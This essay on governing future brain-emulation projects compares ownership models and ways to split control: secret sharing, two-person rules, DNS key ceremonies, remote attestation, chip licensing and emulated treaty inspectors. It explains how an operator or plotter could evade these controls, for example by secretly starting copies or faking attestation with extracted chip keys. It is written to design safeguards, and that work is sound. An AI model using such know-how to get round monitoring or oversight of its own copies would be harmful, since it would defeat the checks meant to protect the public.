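Plotters could benefit from an AI imitation that copies a person's conscience poorly. An emulated general might refuse to order the arrest of the supreme court, but an imitation could be trained to give the order in her voice. Her officers might obey until they checked with her in person. Because an imitation needs no brain scan, the real general could still be alive to deny the order, so the plotters would have to keep her from reaching her officers.

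## Who should own the scanners, software and computers?

A company, a charity, a government or a group of governments could own an emulation project, and any of them would have to restrain the person in charge of the machines. Four questions help to compare these owners:

- Who can dismiss the operator?
- Who can see what is running?
- Can one person order new copies?
- Does the arrangement hold when the stakes rise?

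Suppose Clara runs the only brain emulation project in the world. She has a scan of her able and loyal deputy, and she wants 300 unrecorded copies of him to work in ministries under false names. Someone with the power to dismiss her could stop her, provided the engineers then obeyed her replacement. Someone who could inspect the machines might notice the copies in time. If starting a copy required a second person's consent, she would need an accomplice. These rules would also have to last, because people will probably write them while only fruit fly brains can be emulated, and their successors will have to keep them when emulation is worth trillions of dollars or could decide a war.

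### A regulated private company

A private company is probably the most likely first owner, because it can start work without a treaty or a new law. Nuclear power is the closest guide to supervising such a company, since a regulator of brain scanning would also have to watch for rare disasters. Private companies own most American reactors, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the reactors, keeps inspectors at every plant and can order a plant to close. Governments also supervised the Bell telephone system for decades without running it.

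In March 1987 the NRC learned that control-room staff at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, had been sleeping on duty. It kept both reactors closed for at least two years, and the owner's president resigned. The NRC did much worse in 2001 with Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. It suspected cracks in the reactor's lid and wanted an inspection by the end of the year, but let the owner keep the reactor running until the following February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had waited largely to save the owner money.

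Closing an emulation company could do far more harm than closing a power station. If copies of its templates collected taxes and ran the courts, a regulator who switched them off would shut down part of the government. The threat of closure would therefore get weaker as emulation became more useful.

Clara's board could dismiss her, unless she had founded the company and kept most of the votes. Resident inspectors could check the machines against a list of licensed emulations. If each copy drew a megawatt, 300 extra copies would add 300 megawatts to a site's power use. If each drew a kilowatt, they would add only about 0.03% at a site like Colossus 2, which an inspector could easily miss. A licence could require the regulator to approve every new copy, since Clara could otherwise order 300 as easily as a chief executive now orders 300 laptops.

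### A company under a nonprofit or trust

A charity or trust can hold the deciding votes in a company without depending on its profits, so it should find it easier to dismiss a chief executive who makes the company a lot of money. The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic have tried versions of this arrangement.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015. It created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, and the nonprofit's board stayed in charge of both. On 17 November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). An independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather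 than a dispute over safety.

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but had to take him back because the company was worth little without its staff, who could get jobs elsewhere. In an emulation project, the board's ability to enforce a dismissal would depend on who ran the machines. If people loyal to the board ran them, the board could restore any striking emulated engineers to an earlier saved state. If Clara's people ran them, the copies would keep working for her even after the board dismissed her.

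After the crisis, investors pressed OpenAI to become a more ordinary business. In late 2024 they put in $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI converted, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. OpenAI then proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected. In a May 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the nonprofit would stay in control after all.

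Under the final deal in October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh the public interest alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of it and appoints its directors. The campaign group Not For Private Gain says that only the foundation can appoint directors, but others can also dismiss them. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public* reports that a court has since thrown out Elon Musk's $150 billion lawsuit over the change.

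The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety standards. This gives it real power over an AI company, whose products are mostly used by outside customers. The same power would be less useful against Clara, who would never release her 300 copies. An emulation project would need a committee that could stop copies from running internally.

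Critics doubt that the foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory", because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, though the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, observes the company's meetings but has no vote.

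The foundation also has a lot of money at stake. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If halting a release cut the value of those interests by 1%, the foundation would lose about 40 times what it gave away in 2025. Its directors would not lose the money personally, but they might reasonably worry about the charity's future work.

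A charity can also lose control of the technology by contract. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft keeps rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AI as capable as people arrives, whichever comes first. A similar deal in an emulation project would give an investor the rules for turning a scan into a working mind, even if the charity supervised Clara well.

Anthropic divided control between its founders and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five seats are for people with no financial stake in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. A majority of the founders decides how to cast that vote. Lichtenberg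 (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders' company follows the public shareholders' votes if the founders can't agree, and that its 50.1% vote lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* It would have to elect directors willing to do it. It also has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). If the trustees of an emulation project took a week to replace the directors, Clara's copies, running at ten times human speed, could have the equivalent of ten weeks to prepare.

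The trust's majority on the board has also been fragile. Kingston notes in a forum comment that the trust's appointees became a majority in April 2026. By early October, one of the trust's four seats was vacant, so the board was split three to three. Under the rules at that time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would break any tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). In Clara's project, one well-timed resignation might give her the deciding vote on her own dismissal, unless another rule made her abstain.

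The trust is also not entirely separate from the people it supervises. Anthropic explains that the founders helped choose the first trustees, and that existing trustees now choose new ones in consultation with the company. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees would be a useful check if they could refuse to help the founders, but an emulation project's employees might include copies whom the founders had selected.

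Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and the market valued it at about $2 trillion. *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Amodei promised that day to resist "business or political pressure". Moran (2026) mentions in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that the company had already clashed with the Pentagon that year over military use of its models. But the trust is not publicly known to have ever removed a director against the founders' wishes, so nobody can say how it would perform in a crisis like OpenAI's.

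### One government

The United States government owned the country's whole nuclear industry for several years after the Second World War. In 1946 Congress transferred the Manhattan Project's plants from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The president appointed the commissioners with the Senate's approval, and the law required the commission to keep a committee of Congress fully informed.

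The commission still hid things the public would have wanted to know. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then the commission injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients, mostly without telling them what it was. In April 1947 a commission official told staff to classify documents about human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. A newspaper reporter identified many of the patients in 1993. A government that owned emulations could also cite national security to hide what it did to them, and if it reverted them afterward, they would have no memory of it to report.

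Civilian custody of the bombs also weakened as the Cold War got worse. At first the commission kept the nuclear cores, so the armed forces couldn't use a bomb without its cooperation. In April 1951, during the Korean War, President Truman transferred nine cores to the air force. The military held most of the stockpile by the end of the decade and all the finished weapons by 1967. Each transfer had a military reason, but together they meant the armed forces no longer needed the commission's cooperation to use a bomb.

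A government could protect an emulation project from thieves better than a company could, and voters can at least replace the government. But government ownership gives the copies to someone who already commands soldiers and police. If the president wanted the 300 copies, Clara would have to refuse an order to stop him, and he could dismiss her. The next election might come too late if the copies were already running the police or counting the votes.

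### An international authority

When only the United States had atomic bombs, some of its officials wanted to give the dangerous parts of the technology to an international body. A committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked a group of advisers for a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public electricity company, chaired the group, and Robert Oppenheimer was its leading scientist. The government published their plan, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, in March 1946.

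The advisers thought inspection alone would fail. If countries kept their own nuclear plants, inspectors would have to show that a legal plant was secretly serving an illegal purpose. Those countries would also still have the means to build bombs if the agreement collapsed. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium supplies, own every plant able to make bomb material, and do the most dangerous research itself. Countries and companies could do safer work under licence.

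This would have made cheating much easier to prove. An inspector who found a uranium enrichment plant that the authority didn't own would have needed no further evidence of its purpose. The advisers also wanted to spread the authority's plants among several countries. If one country had seized the plants on its territory, the others would have had plants of their own and perhaps a year to respond.

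The report did not cover how to punish violators. Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the United Nations that June, and Baruch added "condign punishments" for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence. He left governments to agree on the penalties, but insisted that no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working.

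Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, and would work out controls separately. The Soviet government did not want to give up its veto in an organisation where the Americans had more allies, or let foreigners own its mines while the United States still had bombs. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, so it went no further.

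Historians still argue whether better terms could have saved the Baruch Plan. Dropping the demand to give up the veto would have removed one Soviet objection. But Stalin had made building a Soviet bomb an urgent priority in August 1945, and he would probably have refused the milder Acheson-Lilienthal version too.

An emulation authority could also make unlicensed possession an offence. Thousands of microscopes set up to image human brains would have few innocent uses, so a hidden scanning plant would be good evidence of a violation. Computers are harder to police, because the same chips can run AI models or weather forecasts. The authority could own the scanning plants, but for most of the world's data centres it would have to rely on inspection, which the advisers in 1946 wanted to avoid.

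Spreading the sites among several countries would also work less well than it would have for uranium. A country that seized a data centre could copy every mind stored there, whereas seizing an enrichment plant would yield only the uranium inside it. Each extra site with a copy of the scans would add a place where a government could take the whole collection, so the authority would do better to store each set of scans at as few sites as possible.

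Countries may be most likely to agree to a treaty on ownership before any of them is ahead. In 1946, an agreement on atomic weapons would have required the United States to give up bombs it already had, and the Soviet Union to trust it to do so. Nobody has an emulated human to give up now. But few governments will spend effort on a treaty about a technology that may be decades away.

### A consortium with weighted votes

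A smaller group of countries or companies could start a joint project without waiting for everyone else. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is one model for running it. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, although richer members pay more, with Germany paying about a fifth of the budget. The council needs the votes of two-thirds of all members to appoint or dismiss the director-general. The founding treaty forbids military work and requires CERN to publish its results.

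CERN's richer members accept that smaller ones can outvote them partly because a particle accelerator gives nobody power over anyone else. A member that dislikes the cost can also leave, as Spain did in 1969 before rejoining in 1983. In an emulation project, a country that paid a fifth of the cost would be much less likely to accept having the same voting power as one that paid a hundredth.

Intelsat, which a group of countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, tied votes to investment. The United States started with about 61% of the votes. Important decisions needed a share of the vote at least 12.5 percentage points larger than the largest member's, so the United States could block them but couldn't pass them alone. Comsat, an American company, managed the satellites, and the other members couldn't replace it without American consent.

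A permanent agreement in 1973 made the rules more even. Voting shares depended on how much each member used the satellites, up to a limit of 40%. For n governors on the board, an important decision passed if:

(at least 4 governors in favour, with at least 2/3 of the votes) or (at least n − 3 governors in favour)

Suppose an emulation consortium has ten governors. The largest has 40% of the votes, the next three have 15%, 13% and 8%, and the other six have 4% each. The three largest have 68% between them but still need a fourth governor to order new copies. The largest also needs three allies to protect Clara from dismissal, because any seven of the other nine governors can outvote it.

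These rules seem better than CERN's for a project in which some members pay far more than others. But they cover only the board's decisions, and Clara would make 300 secret copies without asking the board. To guard against this, the members would need their own engineers in the data centre, and even then one member's engineers could be helping her.

Weighted votes also don't stop a powerful member from going elsewhere. In 1984 President Reagan approved satellite systems that would compete with Intelsat, and in 2001 Intelsat became a private company. Satellite users probably gained from the competition. If a member left an emulation consortium with copies of the consortium's software and scans, the remaining members would face a new rival that knew exactly how they worked.

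### Separate owners

A law could instead forbid anyone from owning more than one part of the process. One company would scan brains, another would write emulation software, and others would run data centres. Each would have to serve every lawful customer on the same terms, so the scanning company could not favour one government's templates and a data centre could not turn away a rival's emulations.

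American railways show how such a law can fail. Some lines owned coal mines and could use their control of transport against independent mines. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. Three years later the Supreme Court ruled that a railway could still carry coal for a mining company whose shares it owned. Later rulings narrowed this exception. A law for emulation would have to cover shared investors and directors from the start, or one group could own the scanner, software and computer companies under different names.

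Even truly separate ownership would protect some stages better than others. The scanning company and the software company would have to deliver their work to a data centre before anyone could run an emulation. After that, the data centre would have a working mind, and its operator might not need the other companies again. Clara would need the scanning company's help to add a new template, but not to make 300 more copies of her deputy. Technical locks might prevent her from making those copies without permission.

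The duty to serve everyone would require data centres to run any emulation that a customer paid for, even if the customer was a general planning a coup. But if data centres could turn away anyone they distrusted, they could shut out competitors and political opponents. A court or regulator could decide disputed cases, but someone would then have to protect it from capture.

### One owner or several?

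One supervised owner is easier to inspect than several. Good inspectors would be scarce at first, because brain emulation is a small field. An inspectorate with 50 qualified people could put all of them in one building, or only ten in each of five. But if anyone captured the only project, no other project could oppose it.

Suppose that a plotter has a 2% chance each year of capturing any particular owner, that captures are independent, and that nobody reverses them. The numbers are made up, but they show how the risks differ over 20 years.

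| Arrangement | Event | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| One owner of everything | A plotter captures the only project | 33% |
| Five complete and separate projects | A plotter captures at least one | 87% |
| Three owners, each with one essential part | A plotter captures all three | 4% |

With five projects, the capture of at least one is much more likely, but the plotter would then have four rivals. If the scanners, software and computers had three separate owners, the plotter would need to capture all three. The 4% chance of doing so assumes that each part stays essential. If the data centre could run stored minds without the other two, the chance would go back to 33%. A government could also capture all three owners at once by passing an emergency law.

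Several complete projects would also be tempted to race. If requiring a second person to approve each copy slowed work by a tenth, a project could gain on its competitors by dropping the rule, and each might believe the others already had. A single owner would have more time for such precautions, although fewer outsiders could show that a safer method was possible.

Competitors sometimes collude instead. In 2010 the US Justice Department accused Apple, Google, Intel and three other companies of agreeing not to recruit some of one another's employees, and they settled the case. Emulation companies could similarly agree not to accept one another's emulations. An emulation would then have no more chance of leaving its operator with five companies in the market than with one. The companies could also refuse to run inspectors' or critics' copies.

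The case for one supervised owner is strongest at the beginning, when there may be only one working site and few people able to inspect it. It weakens as more people learn how to run emulations and a single owner has more copies to misuse. A consortium with rules like Intelsat's could own the first site, provided that other organisations owned the scanning plants and could later open their own sites. Clara could still start copies secretly unless the machines required someone else's consent. The table shows how each design would work without that requirement.

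| Design | Who can dismiss the operator? | Who can see what is running? | Can one person order new copies? | Does it hold when the stakes rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated private company | Its board, unless a founder has most of the votes; a regulator can close the site | Managers and resident inspectors | Yes, unless the licence forbids it | Doubtful once the government depends on the copies |
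| Company under a nonprofit or trust | Directors chosen wholly or mostly by the nonprofit or trust | Mainly managers, who report to the board | Yes, unless its charter forbids it | OpenAI's board lost in 2023; Anthropic's trust has faced no comparable crisis |
| One government | The head of government or a minister | Officials, and legislators if the law gives them access | Yes, the head of government | Badly if the head of government is the plotter |
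| International authority | Its member states | Its own staff and inspectors from several countries | The director could, unless the treaty requires consent | Countries may refuse to join, or seize the sites they host |
| Consortium with weighted votes | A large enough majority of members | Members' engineers, if they work on site | Not officially, but the site's manager could do it secretly | Only while powerful members prefer to stay |
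| Separate owners | Each company's board, for its own part | Each company sees its own part; a regulator could see all of them | Yes for an existing template, at the data centre; no for a new one | Only while the owners stay separate and don't collude |

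## Could control be split so that no single person commands it?

A project can divide control of a stored brain scan so that no single person can open it. Dividing control of a running mind is much harder, because somebody has to look after the machines it runs on.

Suppose the owners of Clara's project encrypt the scan of her deputy and split the decryption key among nine people, so that any five of them, but no fewer, can unlock the scan. Choosing the nine raises the same problems as choosing a board.

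### Five holders out of nine

Padlocks could in principle split control so that no single person has it. The cryptographer Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, quotes a puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Requiring any five of nine people would still take 126 locks and 70 keys per person.

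Shamir used curves instead. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and five determine a curve of the fourth degree. A decryption key is just a large number, D, and the project splits it like this:

1. It picks a prime number p larger than D. It does all the arithmetic modulo p, which means dividing each result by p and keeping only the remainder.
2. It picks four random numbers, a₁ to a₄, and forms the curve q(x) = D + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴.
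3. It gives the first holder q(1), the second q(2) and so on up to q(9), then destroys D and the curve.
4. When five holders meet, a computer finds the only such curve through their five points. Its value at x = 0 is D.

If the first five holders meet, with shares s₁ to s₅, the last step comes down to:

D = 5s₁ − 10s₂ + 10s₃ − 5s₄ + s₅ (mod p)

Four holders together learn nothing about D. A smaller case shows why. Suppose any two holders can unlock a key, the line is q(x) = 7 + 3x, and p is 11. The key is q(0) = 7, and the first holder's share is q(1) = 10. She knows only that the key plus the slope equals 10 (mod 11), and every key from 0 to 10 fits, each with a different slope.

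If each of the nine holders has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance that at least five are corrupt is:

P = Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(9−k) ≈ 0.0009

That is 0.09%, against 10% for a single holder. The table compares other rules, assuming each holder also has a 10% chance of being dead, ill or unreachable on the day.

| Holders needed | Enough are corrupt to unlock the scan | Too few are available to unlock it |
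|---|---|---|
| One of one | 10% | 10% |
| Three of seven | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| Five of nine | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Eight of nine | about 1 in 12 million | 23% |

These figures depend heavily on the nine people acting independently. If five of them work for one ministry and obey its minister, the risk goes back to at least 10%, because corrupting the minister is enough. Similarly, a 2% chance that some government frightens all nine into cooperating would raise the total risk to about 2.1%, more than 20 times what the formula gives.

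Splitting control failed in one system that required five of nine approvals, because a single company could give all five. In March 2022 thieves took cryptocurrency worth roughly $600 million from Ronin, a payment network for the online game Axie Infinity. Five of Ronin's nine validators, the computers that approve transactions, had to sign each withdrawal. The game's maker, Sky Mavis, ran four of them. According to Sky Mavis' *Back to Building*, the organisation behind a fifth had let the company sign on its behalf in late 2021 to cope with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended that December, but nobody revoked the permission. The thieves, whom the FBI identified as North Korean state hackers, compromised one employee and got the five signatures they needed. Fortune (2022) reported that nobody noticed for six days, until a user couldn't withdraw money. The company then said it would require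 eight of nine signatures.

Shamir's scheme is also vulnerable when the holders put the key back together. If Clara's engineers run the computer that does this, they can keep the key after its first lawful use and never ask the holders again. The holders could instead sign each order to start a copy, as Ronin's validators signed withdrawals, so there would be no shared key to steal. But this works only if the machines refuse unsigned orders.

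### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

American nuclear forces have split control for decades. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) generally requires any operation with a nuclear weapon to have at least two authorised people present who can recognise a wrong or unauthorised step. Under a U.S. Air Force instruction, it is a violation for a lone person even to have the opportunity to tamper with a weapon. In missile silos, the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*.

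Clara's project could adopt most of this. The second engineer would have to understand the emulation software well enough to spot an unlisted copy, so a security guard without that knowledge couldn't fill the role. Two copies of Clara's deputy shouldn't count as two people, since they would probably share his loyalties and make the same mistakes.

The rule restrains only subordinates, though. The president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, and his military advisers must pass on and carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Two officers in a silo can stop each other from launching without an order, but they have no say in whether an order is wise. A two-person rule for Clara's technicians would not restrain Clara either if her signature alone made an order valid. To restrain her, the rule would have to require a second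 person's signature on her orders.

### The keys to the internet's root

The best working example of control shared among outsiders is the protection of the Domain Name System, which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. A single cryptographic key at the top of the system, the root key, lets computers check that nobody has forged the answers. The nonprofit ICANN coordinates the system, and one of its affiliates looks after the key.

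IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside officers to supply their smart cards before the devices that hold the root zone's key-signing key will work. The officers must come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, which handles the next key down. Seven outsiders also hold shares of the key that protects the backups, and five of them can restore it using a threshold scheme like Shamir's. Each must prove once a year that they still have their share. The policy publishes the PIN for every smart card, 11223344, because the security comes from the cards, the safes and the witnesses.

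The officers usually meet four times a year for what engineers call key ceremonies. On 11 October 2026 the root switched to a new key. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) relays ICANN's announcement that the change went as planned, though ICANN was still investigating reports of problems on some systems.

The pandemic tested the arrangement in 2020, when the officers couldn't travel. One option was to use their credentials without them, drilling open their safe deposit boxes if necessary. Myasoedov (2020) objected on the project's mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. In the end, four officers sent their credentials to stand-ins near Los Angeles (Davies, 2020, *Update on KSK Ceremony 41*). The stand-ins were ICANN staff, according to its *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020). Seven people performed the ceremony while the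 officers took part by video, and they planned to produce nine months of signatures instead of the usual three. Normal ceremonies resumed only in 2022, according to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026).

ICANN seems to have handled this about as well as it could, and the officers cooperated. But one organisation's staff still ended up with credentials that the rules had placed with outsiders. Clara could invent an emergency to get the same result. The root's managers had to keep signing because its signatures expire within weeks. An emulation project could adopt a safer emergency rule that it starts no new copies until the credential holders can meet.

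The holders would also have far more to approve. An office that replaced 100 workers every hour would start 2,400 copies a day, so nobody could hold a ceremony for each. The holders might instead approve up to 100 copies of one saved state, for permit work, until Friday. They would then need a way to check that the machines stayed within those limits.

### Can a machine prove what it is running?

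Some processors can prove to a distant person which program they have loaded. This is remote attestation, and it works roughly as follows:

1. The chipmaker gives each processor its own secret signing key.
2. The holders send the processor a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old recording.
3. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program it has loaded, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program.
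4. It signs the fingerprint and the random number together.
5. The holders check the signature with the chipmaker's public records, and compare the fingerprint with that of the version their own experts reviewed.
6. If everything matches, they send their key shares, encrypted so that only the approved program can read them.

Confidential computing adds protection while the program runs. The processor keeps the program's memory encrypted, so an administrator who looks at it sees only scrambled data. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell chips with versions of this feature. For Clara's project, the complete decryption key would then exist only inside a program the holders had approved, and that program could block a 101st copy from starting.

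Attestation shows which program is running, but the reviewers could still have missed a flaw in it. Encryption doesn't stop Clara from reverting the program to an earlier saved state, because she can store an encrypted state and load it again next week without being able to read it. To stop her, the program would have to check with an outside register that each state it loads is the newest one.

The biggest problem is that Clara has the hardware. She can open the case, attach instruments, measure signals that no remote attacker could reach, and practise on spare chips for months. In 2025 academic researchers extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. With such a key, Clara could fake the proof, so that the holders sent their shares to a program they had never approved. Chipmakers generally don't promise that their chips will withstand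 this kind of attack. The holders would need their own guards and cameras around the machines, so they would be relying on the two-person rule again. They would also have to trust the chipmaker and the government that can give it orders.

### Chips that enforce limits

Several proposals for controlling AI would build limits into the chips. In one, a chip does a fixed amount of work and then stops until it receives a new signed licence. In another, a chip can exchange data quickly only with a fixed group of other chips, which limits the size of the system anyone can build. In a third, chips report their location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require this for exported advanced chips. Most of the stronger proposals remain designs or prototypes.

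Licences could limit Clara's total workforce. If an emulation needs about a thousand chips, her 300 secret copies need 300,000. If the holders had licensed only enough chips for the approved staff, she would have to stop 300 legitimate copies to make room, and somebody would probably notice the missing work. But a licence that lasts 30 days would let her keep her workforce running for up to a month after the holders turned against her.

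Limits on how many chips can be connected suit emulation well, because one mind would have to run on many chips that constantly exchange signals. Chips locked into groups of 100 would be nearly useless to a thief who needed a thousand. They would also be useless for large AI models, so their makers would resist. Anyone with older chips could ignore the limit. Whoever signed the licences could shut down every emulation at once, so the signing keys would need at least as much protection as the scans.

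### Could the operator run a mind it cannot read?

In theory, the operator could run an emulation without ever decrypting it by using homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Someone can encrypt 4 and 5, give them to a stranger to add, and decrypt the answer, 9, without the stranger learning any of the three numbers. If the stranger's computer belonged to Clara, she would gain nothing by stealing the contents of its memory.

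Computing this way is often thousands to a million times slower, depending on the method and the task. With a ten-thousandfold slowdown, an emulation that normally needs 10^18 operations per second would need 10^22, more than any data centre now operating can perform. The method may also be poorly suited to emulating brains, because it handles addition and multiplication best, while simulating a neuron requires repeatedly checking whether its voltage has reached a threshold.

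Dragonsphere Report's *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations* (2021) is a newsletter whose author admits to only a modest technical education. It quotes a programmer who had built an encrypted neural network for the American military and describes the same difficulty with threshold-like steps. The newsletter also mentions physically unclonable functions, which use tiny manufacturing differences to give each chip an identity nobody can duplicate. A project could use them to tie a mind to particular chips. If those chips failed, the mind would be lost unless someone kept a backup, which a thief could steal.

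### Inspectors copied from each side

Shulman proposes using emulations as inspectors. He considers two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies from its own superorganism. The states want a treaty to restrict dangerous technology, but neither will let the other's spies into its laboratories.

He proposes a joint team with copies from both sides. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering, and all members can inspect the sensor data. Each member has an independent way to alert the outside world, and all messages are short and public. The team regularly reverts to a saved state, so its members forget any secrets that had nothing to do with a violation.

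Suppose India and Brazil sign such a treaty, and a team inspects a data centre near São Paulo. The Indian inspector, an emulation, sees Brazil's chip designs along with its list of running emulations. If the list is in order, the team sends an all-clear, and she is reverted to her state before the inspection, so she no longer remembers the designs. Brazil can therefore show her far more than it would show a human inspector, who would remember what she saw. This is one of the few good uses anyone has suggested for reversion.

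The scheme needs two additions. Brazil might pause the Indian inspector before she could raise the alarm, so India should treat a missing all-clear as an alarm. An inspector who forgets everything each evening can't notice that a room has lost 40 machines since last month, so the team would need a short permanent log agreed on by both sides.

This arrangement also depends on the protective program. If Brazil broke that program, it could do anything to the Indian inspector that a thief could do to a stolen copy, and then turn her counterparts in every other team against India the same way. Both countries should probably guard the rooms that hold the teams' machines.

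Shulman assumes that each party can trust its own copies, but loyalty tests might miss a template who was a spy from the start. India could reduce that risk by sending three inspectors from different templates, any of whom could raise an alarm. If each template had an independent 10% chance of being compromised, there would be a 0.1% chance that all three were compromised. Having more inspectors would also lead to more false alarms, so an alarm should trigger an investigation rather than a punishment.

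People within India also have conflicting interests. If the prime minister picks all three templates, they may report honestly on Brazil but keep quiet about a plot at home. Shulman's teams protect governments from one another, but to protect citizens as well, the opposition and the courts would have to choose some of the inspectors.

### Giving emulations keys of their own

An emulated official has an interest in who copies her, so the project could require her consent to each new copy. Copying Clara's deputy, for example, would need his signature as well as those of five holders. This veto might protect him even where the law gives him no rights, because the machines would enforce it whether or not he counted as a person.

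He can't rely on a memorised password, since anyone who can read his memory can read that too. His signing key would have to be in a separate device that Clara doesn't control. She could still revert him after each refusal and ask again, so the device should keep a record of every request outside the project and allow, say, one a month. If she needed 60 attempts to get a yes, they would take five years, and the record would show what she was doing.

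A guaranteed channel to the outside would let him report abuse or an illegitimate order before anyone could make him forget it. He might use it to talk each week with an ombudsman whom Clara can't dismiss. But a cheerful conversation with one copy reveals nothing about a copy on another machine, so the ombudsman would also need an attested count of every running copy. The project would reasonably worry about trade secrets leaking through the channel, but limiting the length of messages would help.

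These keys also give the emulation power. If the deputy is loyal to Clara, he will sign for all 300 copies. A veto on copying is therefore safer than the power to order copies, and it should be added to the requirement for the other holders' signatures. An official with a veto might also use it to bargain when the project urgently needed more copies of him, a problem employers already face with staff who are hard to replace.

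### What these locks cannot repair

Splitting control doesn't help if five of the nine holders are honest but believe a lie about why the government needs 300 more copies. It also fails if enough holders agree with the plotters, or if a legislature orders all nine to hand over their shares and they obey. Choosing holders in different countries would make a single order less effective, but the machines are in one country, whose police can seize them.

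The locks also cannot protect a scan that has leaked after decryption. Suppose an engineer copies the deputy's complete map from a machine's memory and sends it abroad. Shamir's method lets the project issue new shares without changing the key, so a thief who has collected four old shares cannot combine them with a new one. The project can also change the key and encrypt its own files again. Neither step affects the engineer's copy, which is not encrypted. Limits on chips might make that copy hard to run, but only while a mind needs a thousand chips working together and chips without limits are scarce. Those conditions may not last, and whoever has the copy can keep it until they change.
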